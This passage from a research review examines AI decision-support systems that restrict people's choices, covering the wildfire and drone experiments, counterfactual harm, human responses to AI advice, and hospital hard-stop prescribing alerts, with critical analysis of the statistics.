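Researchers disagree about how encouraging this evidence is. De Toni and colleagues cite a handful of studies as evidence that conformal sets may help experts make more accurate predictions. Hullman and colleagues consider the value of the sets for human decisions "elusive", because it is unclear how a coverage guarantee relates to people's goals and to how they make decisions. A person might treat the set as a shortlist, as a sign of how uncertain the AI is, or as a check on an answer they already have, and the same guarantee could be useful for one of these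 purposes and misleading for another.

A system could also decide case by case whether to show the set. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) studies this kind of selective disclosure, using answers from the lenient version of the photograph experiment and from people who saw no set. Withholding a set avoids misleading the person and leaves them free to choose any option.

### Fighting a wildfire from a shorter list

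Many real decisions come in sequences where one choice affects the next, unlike the separate answers in the photograph task. To study such sequences, Straitouri and colleagues (AISTATS 2026) built the wildfire game described earlier. They recruited 1,600 people through Prolific, each of whom played ten games after a tutorial and a short comprehension test.

The map has 100 tiles. Each healthy tile has one to nine trees, and tiles with more trees catch fire more easily. At each step, a burning tile has a 10% chance of igniting a neighbour with one tree and a 90% chance of igniting a neighbour with nine. A burning tile burns out after three steps. The player puts out one burning tile per step, which stops it from spreading but doesn't save the tile. The game ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left. A good player looks ahead, since a small fire beside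 dense forest can do more damage than a large one where trees are sparse.

The AI was a neural network that had learned the game over 150,000 practice rounds. For each burning tile, it estimated how well the rest of the game would go if the player put that tile out. It made a mistake when it scored a worse tile above a better one.

The AI and the player see the same map, so whatever the players contributed must have come from noticing weaknesses in the AI's ranking.

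### What the margin means

The player can select only the tiles whose rescaled score is within the margin, ε, of the best. Because of the rescaling, the same margin can restrict the player most when the choice matters least. Suppose the AI predicts that the player will lose 20 more tiles after the top-scoring move, and 20.2, 20.4 or 21 after the other three. The rescaled scores are 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0. A margin of 0.1 leaves only the top-scoring move, although the runner-up would lead to just 0.2 more lost tiles. On another map, the predicted losses might be 20, 22, 40 and 50. The runner-up now scores 0.93 and stays available, although it would lead to two more lost tiles. Straitouri and colleagues use one margin for every situation and note that varying it might improve results.

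Without the random boost to the scores, a tile that scores 0.90 would be unavailable at a margin of 0.099 and available at 0.101. If many players made a bad move by choosing that tile, results could differ sharply between these two almost identical margins, and the best margin would be harder to find. The system draws the boost from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01 and ignores the sign, so the boost is never negative. With the boost, the tile is available about 5% of the time at a margin of 0.08, about 32% of the time at 0.09, and always at 0.10 or more.

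Straitouri and colleagues prove that results must therefore change smoothly. If you add up how much the probability of each possible option set changes between margins ε and ε′, the total is at most

(2√2 / (σ√π)) × |ε − ε′|,

where σ is the standard deviation of the bell curve. The number of options doesn't appear in this formula, so the bound is no weaker for a task with thousands of them.

The matching bound on players' results is too loose to be useful in practice. It multiplies the constant above by the largest possible reward in one step and divides by (1 − γ)², where γ is the *discount factor*, which makes each step count slightly less than the one before. With the game's values, σ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this gives about 1.6 million times the largest one-step reward, although a player can lose at most 100 tiles. Straitouri and colleagues instead used 150 as the figure for how quickly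 results can change, which the search for the best margin requires.

### Finding the best margin

The search for the best margin, which the previous section outlined, begins by testing margins of 0.25 and 0.75 in four games each. Each later round uses narrower intervals, more games and a stricter standard. With the settings that Straitouri and colleagues used, the first three rounds look like this:

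| Round | Width of each interval | Games at each midpoint | Discard if behind the best by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 38.5 points |
| 2 | 0.25 | 16 | 19.25 points |
| 3 | 0.125 | 64 | 9.6 points |

Early rounds are cheap and discard only terrible margins. Later rounds are expensive, but the search has fewer intervals left to examine.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the search on the results of the recorded games. With the same number of games, it chose better margins than a search that spread its games evenly over 100 settings. In one run that they show in detail, it found the best margin with a budget of 30,000 games. People had played only a little over half that many, so the search must have reused some results. A designer who had to pay people for each new game might not be able to afford such a thorough search.

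The evidence that the search works comes from these replays. Straitouri and colleagues prove that it finds a nearly optimal margin with a probability of at least 1 − δ, but their formula gives a δ greater than 1 for the settings in these tests, so the proof provides no guarantee here.

### Results in tiles

Before the main experiment, 30 volunteers played 200 games without help. Straitouri and colleagues built simulated players to match these volunteers, and the simulated players did best with margins between 0 and 0.3. The main experiment therefore used steps of 0.01 in that range and wider steps above it, with 400 games for each margin.

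At the best margin, around 0.1, players' average reward was 29.65% higher than that of unaided players and 2.31% higher than that of the AI alone. These percentages need translating, because rewards in this game are negative. Players lose one point for each tile that catches fire, so a reward that is 29.65% higher means about 29.65% fewer tiles lost. If unaided players lost an average of 40 tiles, the results would be:

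| Who chooses | Tiles lost per game |
|---|---|
| Player alone | 40 |
| AI alone | 28.8 |
| Player, from tiles within the best margin | 28.1 |

(The 40 is only an example, and the figures ignore discounting, which makes late losses count slightly less.)

The AI playing alone would have achieved about 94% of the gain over unaided players, however many tiles they lost. In this example, the player's choices save a further two thirds of a tile per game. Even if the AI alone lost the entire map, a 2.31% improvement would save only a little over two tiles.

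Players with the system did slightly better than the AI, and the difference was statistically significant when Straitouri and colleagues pooled the games with margins from 0.08 to 0.12. They were also at least as likely as the AI to reach any given score, so the advantage didn't depend on a few exceptional games.

Straitouri and colleagues chose the best margin using the same games they used to calculate its advantage. Picking the setting with the highest average out of many tends to select one that was lucky as well as good. Pooling neighbouring margins reduces this problem, as does the fact that several margins beat the AI, but some of it remains, and the significance test doesn't allow for it. A cleaner test would choose the margin from half of the games and measure its advantage in the other half. Luck might account for some of the 2% gain over the AI, though it could hardly account for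 the 30% gain over unaided players.

The photograph experiment has the same weakness, since Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found the best error rate by checking every setting on the same photographs they used to measure accuracy. They also drew only one calibration sample of 120 photographs, and a different sample would have given somewhat different sets.

### Why the best margin can't do worse on average

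In principle, the best margin is at least as good as either the person or the AI, for a simple reason. Let *V*(ε) be the average result with margin ε. A margin of 1 is the same as letting people play unaided, and a margin of 0 is the same as letting the AI play alone. Both are among the settings on offer, so

max *V*(ε) ≥ max{*V*(0), *V*(1)}.

If narrowing the choice didn't help, the best margin would be 0 or 1. The experiment therefore had to show that a margin in between was better than both, and by how much.

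The argument applies to true averages, but a designer has only estimates. If these come from too few games, the margin that looks best may be worse than a margin of 0 or 1. The random boost also makes a margin of 0 slightly different from the AI alone, because a tile that scores almost as well as the top-scoring tile will sometimes remain available.

Restricting choices can improve the average result and still make some players or decisions worse. An unusually skilled player might do better with a free choice, even if the average player does much worse. On some turns, the system will fade the tile that the player would have picked and that would have saved the most forest. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) examines cases where people would have been right alone but fail because of the restriction.

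At its best setting, the photograph system can't do worse than people alone, because a low enough error rate gives them all 16 labels. But no error rate reproduces the classifier working alone, because a threshold high enough to leave one label for clear photographs leaves none for unclear ones, and people then choose from the full list. The design therefore didn't guarantee that people using the system would beat the classifier, although they did in the experiment.

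### Who took part, and for how long

The photograph paper calls its participants "experts", but they were paid online workers, and recognising a bicycle takes no special training. Real experts would probably make fewer mistakes alone, and they might resent the restriction more. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that their results may not generalise and call for studies with professionals such as doctors. They point out that such studies would be expensive, since even their study without professionals cost £7,150. The wildfire study cost £5,280.

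Each experiment covers a single task. The wildfire study had no lenient version, so only the photograph study compares strict restriction with a system that people can overrule. The same research group designed both systems and ran both experiments, so an independent replication with a different task would be more informative than another large sample of the same kind.

The sessions were short. The wildfire consent form gave an expected length of at most 20 minutes, and the top-scoring 10% of players earned double pay. People can probably tolerate almost any restriction for that long, especially when they could earn a bonus. If restriction slowly reduces motivation or skill, as work psychologists and aviation regulators fear, experiments this short would not detect it.

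Neither study reports asking participants how free they felt to make their own decisions. Players may have enjoyed having fewer burning tiles to consider, or they may have felt they were just clicking where the AI steered them, and their scores would be the same either way.

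## What happens when the right option is removed

Suppose a blurred photograph shows a bear, and the system leaves only "dog" and "cat" to choose from. Someone who recognises the bear now has to give a wrong answer. Straitouri and colleagues use the term *counterfactual harm* for cases like this, where a person gets something wrong with the system that they would have got right alone. Removing the right option doesn't cause this harm to someone who would have mistaken the bear for a dog anyway.

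### Counting the harm

Let *ŷ* be the answer a person gives alone, *ŷ*<sub>C</sub> the answer the same person would give to the same case with the system, and *y* the correct answer. The harm in one case is

max{0, 1{*ŷ* = *y*} − 1{*ŷ*<sub>C</sub> = *y*}},

which is 1 if the person is right alone and wrong with the system, and 0 otherwise. Average harm, *H*, is the share of cases where this happens.

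Someone might be harmed because the set lacks the correct option, or because a shorter list somehow draws them to a wrong option even though the correct one is there. Under counterfactual monotonicity, a shorter list never misleads anyone in this way, so harm comes only from missing options:

*H* = P(*ŷ* = *y* and *y* ∉ *C(x)*).

A designer can estimate this harm without letting anyone use the system, using only a record of people's unaided answers, the correct answers, and the sets the system would have shown. Straitouri and colleagues contrast their definition of harm with an earlier one by Richens and others, which starts from the answers people give with the system. To measure harm that way, a designer would have to deploy the system, which might harm people.

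In the worked example, people are right 60% of the time alone, coverage is 92% and the pick rate is 90%. Suppose people would have solved half of the other 8% of cases alone. Then 100 cases divide up like this:

| | Right alone | Wrong alone |
|---|---|---|
| Set contains the correct option | 56 | 36 |
| Set lacks the correct option | 4 | 4 |

The system causes errors in four cases that people would have got right without it. With the system, people get 82.8 cases right. They would have got 56 of these right without it, so the system corrects 26.8 errors. The net gain is 22.8 correct decisions, and the system corrects almost seven errors for each one it causes.

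Joint accuracy shows only the net gain, so it would be the same for a system that corrected 22.8 decisions and made no correct decision wrong. The difference matters if each decision concerns a different patient, because a patient whose doctor would have been right does not benefit from other patients' better diagnoses.

### Setting a limit on harm

A designer who wants to keep harm below a limit, such as 1%, can use a calibration sample much as one would to set coverage:

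1. Collect *n* cases with known correct answers, each with the answer a person gave alone.
2. For each setting of the system, count the cases in which the person was right but the set would have left out the correct option. Call this number *k*.
3. Keep every setting for which (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no higher than the limit.

The rule is cautious because adding 1 to *k* counts the next case as if the system were certain to spoil it. With a limit of 1%, a setting may spoil up to nine of 999 calibration cases, but none if there are only 99. Lengthening the sets never raises *k*, so if one setting qualifies, every setting with longer sets does too.

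The guarantee covers average harm in new cases that resemble the calibration cases. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that harm could differ greatly between demographic groups even when the average is acceptable, and that their definition of harm treats all wrong answers as equally bad.

It also depends on counterfactual monotonicity. Under interventional monotonicity, the weaker assumption that shorter lists help on average, unaided answers give a range for harm instead of a single figure:

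P(right alone, option missing) ≤ *H* ≤ P(right alone, option missing) + P(wrong alone, option present).

In the example, harm could be anywhere from 4% to 40%. The 36-point difference is the share of cases in which people are wrong alone although the set contains the correct option. The assumption implies that, when the set contains the correct option, people are wrong with the system no more often than they are alone. In the worst case, they are wrong with the system just as often, and each of those errors is in a case they would have gotten right alone.

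The upper limit is very loose. A system that removed no options would harm nobody, yet the formula would still give an upper limit of 40%, the unaided error rate. Straitouri and colleagues found a limit of about 23% for one of their classifiers at every setting, and simulated people working alone got about 23% of the same photographs wrong. A designer who has tested the system can narrow the range. In the example, people make 9.2 errors per 100 cases when the correct option is in the set, so harm can't exceed 13.2%.

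To guarantee a limit on harm under the weaker assumption, the designer has to divide that limit between the two terms of the upper bound. Longer sets reduce the first term but increase the second, so only a limited range of settings can qualify, and there may be none. A 1% limit cannot be guaranteed this way in the example, because even one-option sets would contain the correct answer in at least 20 of the 40 cases that people get wrong alone. A designer who promises harm below 1% is therefore relying on counterfactual monotonicity, which nobody can test.

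### The price of a 1% limit

Straitouri and colleagues tested this on the noisy photographs, with five classifiers and the unaided answers of 145 people. They estimated accuracy with the same kind of choice model as in the earlier simulations, then checked the pattern against real answers from the photograph experiment. Every system that removed any options caused some harm. At the noise level of that experiment, a 1% limit on harm ruled out the most accurate systems.

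Limiting harm may sacrifice little accuracy, though. With larger calibration samples, the most accurate settings, which had harm close to 1%, qualified more often, so part of the loss came from the caution that a small sample requires. On clearer photographs, accuracy and harm hardly conflicted. In De Toni and colleagues' simulations on the same photographs, the best conformal sets raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points. If harm was about 1% there too, the system corrected roughly 16 answers for each one it spoiled.

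The mathematics does not determine how much harm to accept or what to count as harm. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* builds prediction sets that balance counterfactual harm against complementarity. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) covers exchanges in which the person and the AI each propose sets of options over several rounds. With several rounds, harm no longer has one obvious definition, so the method lets users write their own rule for when harm counts and controls how often the system breaks it.

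*Counterfactual Harm* (2025) objects to the whole idea as a basis for decisions. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment, so even a perfect randomised experiment can only put bounds on the harm. The measure can also rank options in a circle. Suppose three treatments would leave three patients in these states of health, where 3 is best:

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 |
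|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Treatment B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Treatment C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Switching from B to A harms one patient, and switching from A to B harms two, so A looks safer than B. By the same reasoning, B looks safer than C, and C looks safer than A.

A circle like this can't arise when every answer is either right or wrong, because the harm from switching one way minus the harm from switching back equals the difference in accuracy. But many medical decisions don't have such clear-cut answers. *Counterfactual Harm* recommends a measure based on average outcomes under each treatment, which an experiment can estimate. However, averages alone can't separate the four spoiled decisions in the worked example from the 26.8 corrected ones, and counterfactual harm was defined to make that distinction.

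### When people are free to refuse

An AI that only recommends "dog" does no harm if the person ignores it and answers "bear". How much safer advice is than removing options depends on how often people reject wrong recommendations.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. Each person judged 16 cars with advice from GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Participants refused only 35% to 44% of the wrong advice, depending on how much information they saw about the AI's assessment. They also refused 23% to 32% of the right advice. Per 100 decisions, refusals corrected 9.7 of the AI's errors and overturned 20.8 of its correct answers. Participants were right 62% to 67% of the time, and would have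 been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all the advice.

Giving participants more information didn't help them spot the AI's errors. Some saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the technical details, as well as its overall one. They accepted right advice more often (74.7%, against 69.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.8%, against 41.9%).

This experiment can't measure counterfactual harm, because nobody judged the cars unaided and some of the people who accepted wrong advice would have been wrong anyway. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions in educational tutoring, included people who saw no AI suggestions. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and online participants 75.5% of the time, so the tutors' expertise protected them only a little. People without suggestions were wrong less often on the same questions,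 so the wrong labels must have misled some of the people who saw them.

Other studies found much more resistance to wrong advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with AI help, and wrong advice led them to abandon a correct first answer only 1.7% of the time. When several AIs gave the same wrong answer, the rate rose to over 10%.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, all on two-way choices such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. When the AI disagreed with them, people kept a right first answer 80% of the time but switched from a wrong one only 34% of the time.

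These results differ partly because they are based on different groups. The 80% covers only people who were right to begin with, while the 35% to 44% in the car experiment covers everyone who received wrong advice, including those who had no better answer of their own. People may also find it easier to resist advice once they have committed to an answer. If so, asking for an answer first protects people from bad advice but makes good advice less useful.

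### Less harm, smaller gain

The averages that Berger and colleagues report are enough for a rough comparison of advice with the tightest kind of restriction. In about 13 of every 100 cases, the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. In about 21, it was the other way round. Let *a* be the share of right contrary advice that people accept and *b* the share of wrong contrary advice that they accept. Then, in percentage points,

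gain over working alone = 21*a* − 13*b*.

People accepted 34% of the right advice (*a*) and 20% of the wrong advice (*b*), so advice corrected 7.1 answers and spoiled 2.6, for a net gain of 4.5 points. If the AI's answer had been the only option, *a* and *b* would both have been 100%, which would have corrected all 21 answers and spoiled all 13, for a net gain of 8 points. Plain advice therefore spoiled only a fifth as many answers while producing a little over half of the net gain. To match the AI's accuracy while still rejecting 80% of the wrong advice, people would have had to accept about half of the right advice instead of a third.

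Whether a single option or advice is better depends on how bad it is to turn a right answer into a wrong one. If that is no worse than leaving a wrong answer uncorrected, the single option is better. If it is more than about a third worse, advice is better. A longer option set might do better than either, but when a question has only two possible answers, a longer set would include both and restrict nothing.

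Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested something close to a lenient two-option set. Participants answered questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, was least confident. They saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and could still answer something else. They were right 38.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for people without help and 37.7% for the model. Their lead over the model was less than one question out of the 122 in the test.

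Most of the improvement came from people following the model when it was right. Seeing two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. So even when they saw a second answer, people corrected few of the model's mistakes.

### Hospital alerts that block an order

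Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of the drug safety alerts they get from prescribing software, according to research cited in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*. Many of these overrides are probably sensible, because many of the alerts aren't clinically relevant.

Some hospitals have responded with *hard-stop alerts*, which block an order until the prescriber takes a further step, usually calling the pharmacy. These alerts apply fixed rules, such as "never these two drugs together", rather than using AI to estimate what the particular patient needs. They can show how professionals react when software removes an option in real work, but not how often an AI would remove the right option.

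In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe how they and their colleagues tested such an alert in a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic combination. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians to warn them, but some clinicians kept prescribing the drugs together.

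The trial began in August 2006 and randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the new alert or the usual phone call. Clinicians who got the alert read that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. The alert was nearly a hard stop. Clinicians could get past it only by calling the pharmacist or by entering on the screen that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They used the pneumonia exception for seven alerts.

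After 57% of the 194 alerts, clinicians facing the block did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the comparison group, where the software recorded 148 orders that would have set off an alert, the figure was 13.5%. The block's effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end.

The researchers also checked each month for patients whose treatment had suffered, and found four in the alert group. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two received warfarin one and three days late. The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board judged the delays serious enough to stop the trial. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, the board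 stopped it after six months. The board had been so sure the alert would work that it at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny it to the comparison group.

The alerts concerned only 52 patients, and four of them, about one in 13, had a needed treatment delayed or left out. With so few cases, this rate is very uncertain. The trial also can't show whether the alert did more good than harm, because nobody established how many patients bled after taking both drugs. The main measure of success doesn't answer this either, because it counted any order that a clinician dropped as a good outcome, even if the patient needed the drug.

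TechTarget reported on a 2018 systematic review of hard-stop alerts by Powers and colleagues. The reviewers thought hard stops had an important role but called for careful assessment of possible harms and for testing with users. Clinicians accepted the alerts well in two of the reviewed studies, and researchers in one of them attributed this to how rarely the alerts appeared.

Strom drew a stricter conclusion in HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* (CPOE is the computerised ordering of drugs and tests). He recommended using hard alerts "extremely judiciously", for example to stop a doctor prescribing isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. This means removing an option only when it is almost never the right one. Warfarin with the antibiotic didn't meet that standard, because some patients urgently needed both.

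The alert's designers knew about one exception in advance and could build it into the screen. An AI that ranks options by learned scores has no list of exceptions. It could consider more of the patient's circumstances and so block fewer orders needlessly, but its mistakes would be harder to foresee.

### Ways to reopen a closed option

Letting people overrule the system whenever they like is the simplest way to deal with a system that sometimes removes the right option, but it lowered accuracy in the photograph experiment. In the car experiment, being free to refuse the advice led to about 11 fewer correct decisions in every 100 than accepting all of it.

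A designer could instead make overruling possible but inconvenient, as the drug alert did. This should improve accuracy if it mainly deters people who are unsure and mistaken. But having to make a phone call may deter a busy doctor who is right as easily as one who is wrong, and even delays of a day or more were enough to end the Philadelphia trial.

The system could also reopen the choice automatically when the AI is unsure. Xu and colleagues tested a related design on 1,586 questions, using the model's answer when the model was confident and people's answers when it wasn't. Accuracy was 69.3%, against 68.9% for the model alone. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, and offering only the model's answer would have spoiled those decisions. The design prevented little of this harm because the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right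 ones, so its confidence couldn't be used to identify those questions.

In the design Berger and colleagues propose, one person and the AI answer separately, and if they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie, so it takes two people to overrule the AI. This was more accurate than plain advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The table compares the designs, using the same rough averages as before.

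| Per 100 cases | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 7.1 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| A second person breaks ties | 14.9 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| The AI's answer is final | 21 | 13 | 8 |

Having a second person break ties between the first person and the AI achieves about the same net gain as obeying the AI, with roughly half the harm. It still turns more right answers into wrong ones than plain advice does, because cases that mislead the AI often mislead people too. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person sided with the AI 53% of the time. Across all cases the AI got wrong, tie-breaking was about 17 percentage points less accurate than people working alone.

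Using a second person to break ties also requires more staff. The first person and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and each disagreement took up a second person's time. In the five datasets where Berger and colleagues could compare individuals, tie-breakers from the least accurate third of participants made results one to three points worse than plain advice did. Those from the most accurate third made results about six to 17 points better, with the largest gains when the first judge was weakest. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest that a hospital could let junior doctors make the first judgement and call on senior doctors only to settle disagreements with the AI.

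## The drone experiment on accuracy, speed, task load and autonomy

Unlike the photograph and wildfire experiments, the drone experiment described in the first section measured both how well people chose and how free they felt. Faas and colleagues posted a preprint in October 2024 and published the study in June 2026 at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. They tested whether an AI that narrows people's options helps them decide correctly, and whether it makes their work feel less free and less worthwhile.

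### Nine emergencies people could solve, and one they couldn't

The researchers recruited 280 people through Prolific and kept 274 after applying data-cleaning rules they had registered in advance. The participants were in four groups of 68 or 69 people, which had one, two, four or six selectable actions throughout. With groups of this size, the experiment was very likely to detect a medium-sized difference among them but could easily miss a small one.

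Participants first read about the drone's sensors, the kinds of emergency and the possible actions, and did one practice round. They then watched ten 40-second videos of simulated flights. Thirty seconds into each video, a sound signalled an emergency and the screen highlighted the relevant sensor readings. Ten seconds later, the buttons replaced the video, and the participant had seven seconds to select an action or reject them all. Some emergencies came from bad weather, such as wind above a threshold that participants didn't know, and others from a broken camera or propeller, a low battery or an obstacle ahead.

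The scenarios came from *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues, 2024), which used them to test different ways of alerting a drone's controller. For the new experiment, the researchers picked scenarios in which only one action would save the drone, so that people with two or four options could still choose wrongly. In the first nine rounds, the simulated AI always left that action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience at least one crash and could answer questions about it.

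After each decision, participants answered three written questions about their reasoning and then learned whether they had saved the drone and, if not, why it had crashed. After rounds 1, 5, 9 and 10, they also rated the task on seven-point scales.

Faas and colleagues consider the group with one live button realistic, even though there is little reason to ask a person to press the only button that works. Their reason is that laws such as the European Union's AI Act require people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and some of those people may end up approving whatever the AI recommends.

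### One option beat the rest on accuracy

People with one selectable action were far more accurate than people with two, four or six. The researchers compared the groups with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all participants by accuracy and checks whether the groups' ranks differ by more than chance would explain. The test statistic, *H*, was 128.88. With four groups, anything above about 7.8 is significant at the usual 5% level. In pairwise comparisons, the one-option group was more accurate than each of the others (*p* < .001 in every case), and no other pair differed significantly.

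The one-option group was almost guaranteed to succeed. Coverage was 100% in the first nine rounds, so joint accuracy depended only on how often people picked the correct action. People with one active button could fail only by rejecting it or running out of time, while random guessing would be right 50% of the time with two buttons, 25% with four and 17% with six. The one-option group's score was essentially the AI's own score, which the researchers had fixed at 100%, so complementarity was impossible.

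The people in the one-option group may even have made things slightly worse. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on how responsible the same participants felt, reports how often people rejected every action. The one-option group did so in 22 of 700 decisions, compared with 11 in the two-option group, 6 in the four-option group and 11 in the six-option group. Any rejection in the first nine rounds crashed a drone that would have survived if the AI had acted on its own.

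A less accurate AI might still have given the one-option group the best results. By the ninth round, people with all six actions chose the right one roughly 61% of the time. If the AI's single action had been right in 80% of emergencies, and the one-option group had nearly always accepted it, that group would have saved more drones than people with all six actions. But full automation would have saved at least as many.

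### Why two options did no better than six

More surprisingly, narrowing six options to two had no significant effect on accuracy, even though that alone would raise a random guesser's accuracy by 33 percentage points.

The overall test averages nine rounds and so cannot show whether the groups differed early on. The researchers also used linear mixed models, a kind of regression that allows for repeated answers from the same person, to estimate accuracy in the three groups that had a choice. The coefficients work out roughly as follows:

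| Selectable actions | Random guess | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 48% | 70% | 62% |
| 4 | 25% | 46% | 57% | 60% |
| 6 | 17% | 33% | 50% | 61% |

In round one, people with six options were about 15 points less accurate than people with two, a significant difference in the regression. The gap was about 20 points in round five and had almost disappeared by round nine. So narrowing the choice may have helped beginners, while people with more options needed longer to learn which actions worked. They could learn because they received feedback after every round.

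This evidence is only suggestive. Each person made only one decision in round one, so a 15-point gap amounts to about ten people out of 68. But the overall test doesn't show that the groups were equally accurate either. Faas and colleagues saw accuracy trend downward as the number of options rose, and an experiment of this size can't distinguish a modest trend from chance.

In the first round, the two-option group scored 48%, no better than a coin toss, although people with four or six options did much better than guessing. A likely reason is how the AI chose which actions to remove. According to Faas and colleagues, it always removed the most unsuitable ones, so the wrong action left beside the correct one was probably the most tempting. If few people would have chosen the four worst actions anyway, greying them out would prevent few mistakes.

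The same problem arose in the earlier example with ten options, where removing eight unpopular ones helped much less than removing one lookalike. An AI that removed only the most tempting wrong action would have left five buttons available, yet it might have helped more than one that left two. The experiment therefore shows that one way of narrowing a choice had little lasting effect on accuracy, but it doesn't show that the number of options has no effect.

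### Faster decisions and a slightly lighter task

The one-option group also decided faster than each of the other groups (*H* = 28.79, with *p* < .001 for each comparison), and the other three didn't differ significantly from one another. The groups were close in round one, when people with one option took 4.0 seconds and the others took between 3.9 and 4.5. By round nine, people with one option took 2.9 seconds and the others took 3.5 or 3.6.

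Saving a little over half a second could matter if a drone is about to hit something, but people still took almost three seconds to press the only button that worked. They may have been comparing the action with what they had just seen in the video, or looking for the working button. If the AI is always right, this time is wasted, because the drone could have acted immediately.

For *task load*, participants rated how mentally demanding the task was and how rushed its pace felt. The one-option group gave lower ratings than the four- and six-option groups (*H* = 30.71, *p* < .001 for both comparisons), but not significantly lower than the two-option group. Across the four questionnaires, ratings averaged 3.1 with one option, 3.3 with two, and 3.5 with four or six.

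These differences are small, and the regression gives weaker evidence for them than the overall test does. It estimates the gap between one option and six at 0.3 to 0.45 points, with a standard error of about 0.2, so the true gap could be close to zero.

Even with six buttons and seven seconds, people rated the task load below 4, the midpoint of the scale. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether restriction helps people who are overloaded, such as a controller watching several drones at once. Every group also had to scan the same readings in the same ten seconds before the buttons appeared, so removing buttons could not lighten that part of the work.

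### Less autonomy and less meaning

Participants in the one-option group reported less autonomy than those in each of the other groups (*H* = 38.35, with *p* < .001 for each comparison). Participants also rated two statements measuring meaningfulness, "The work I do is important" and "The work I do is meaningful". These ratings also differed between groups (*H* = 15.52, *p* = .001). The one-option group gave lower ratings than the two-option (*p* = .02) and six-option (*p* = .001) groups, but not significantly lower than the four-option group.

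The researchers measured motivation by asking whether the task was fun, and the answers didn't differ significantly between the groups. They also asked whether people felt fulfilled by the task, but this correlated so strongly with motivation that the results were nearly identical.

The regression coefficients give these average ratings across the four questionnaires:

| Selectable actions | Autonomy | Meaningfulness | Motivation |
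|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.2 |

Going from two options to one, which removed all choice, lowered perceived autonomy by 0.6 points, while going from six options to two lowered it by only about 0.2. The contrast was smaller for meaningfulness, which fell by 0.4 points from two options to one and by 0.2 from six to two.

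The autonomy result partly reflects the wording of the questionnaire. One of its two statements was about being restricted by the available actions, so participants who agreed with it after seeing five grey buttons may only have been describing the screen. The other statement, about being able to decide independently how to prevent crashes, better measures how people felt, but the published comparison combines the two.

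The one-option group's average of 4.1, slightly above the midpoint, is surprisingly high for people who could only accept or reject what the AI offered. Some may have thought of rejecting the action as a real decision. Others may have agreed with both statements. The researchers reversed the score for the statement about restriction, so a person who gave both statements a 6 would receive a 6 and a 2, which average to 4. A score near the midpoint can therefore mean that someone felt moderately free or that they saw some truth in both statements.

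The ratings of meaningfulness are better evidence that restriction has a downside, because those statements don't mention options. People who only approved the AI's action found the work somewhat less worthwhile, even though they saved almost every drone. Their success apparently didn't make up for having no say in how to save the drones, although the difference was only about half a point on a seven-point scale.

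Each participant had the same number of options throughout, which may have softened their reactions. Those with two active buttons had never done the main task with six. An experienced operator whose employer installs a restrictive system would know what they had lost, and might mind the restriction much more than these participants did.

### Did the effects grow over time?

Faas and colleagues report that the effects on autonomy and meaningfulness grew stronger over time. The table shows how far the one-option group's ratings were below the other groups' in each questionnaire, again calculated from the regression.

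| One option compared with | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: two options | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Autonomy: four options | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Autonomy: six options | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Meaningfulness: two options | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Meaningfulness: four options | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Meaningfulness: six options | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

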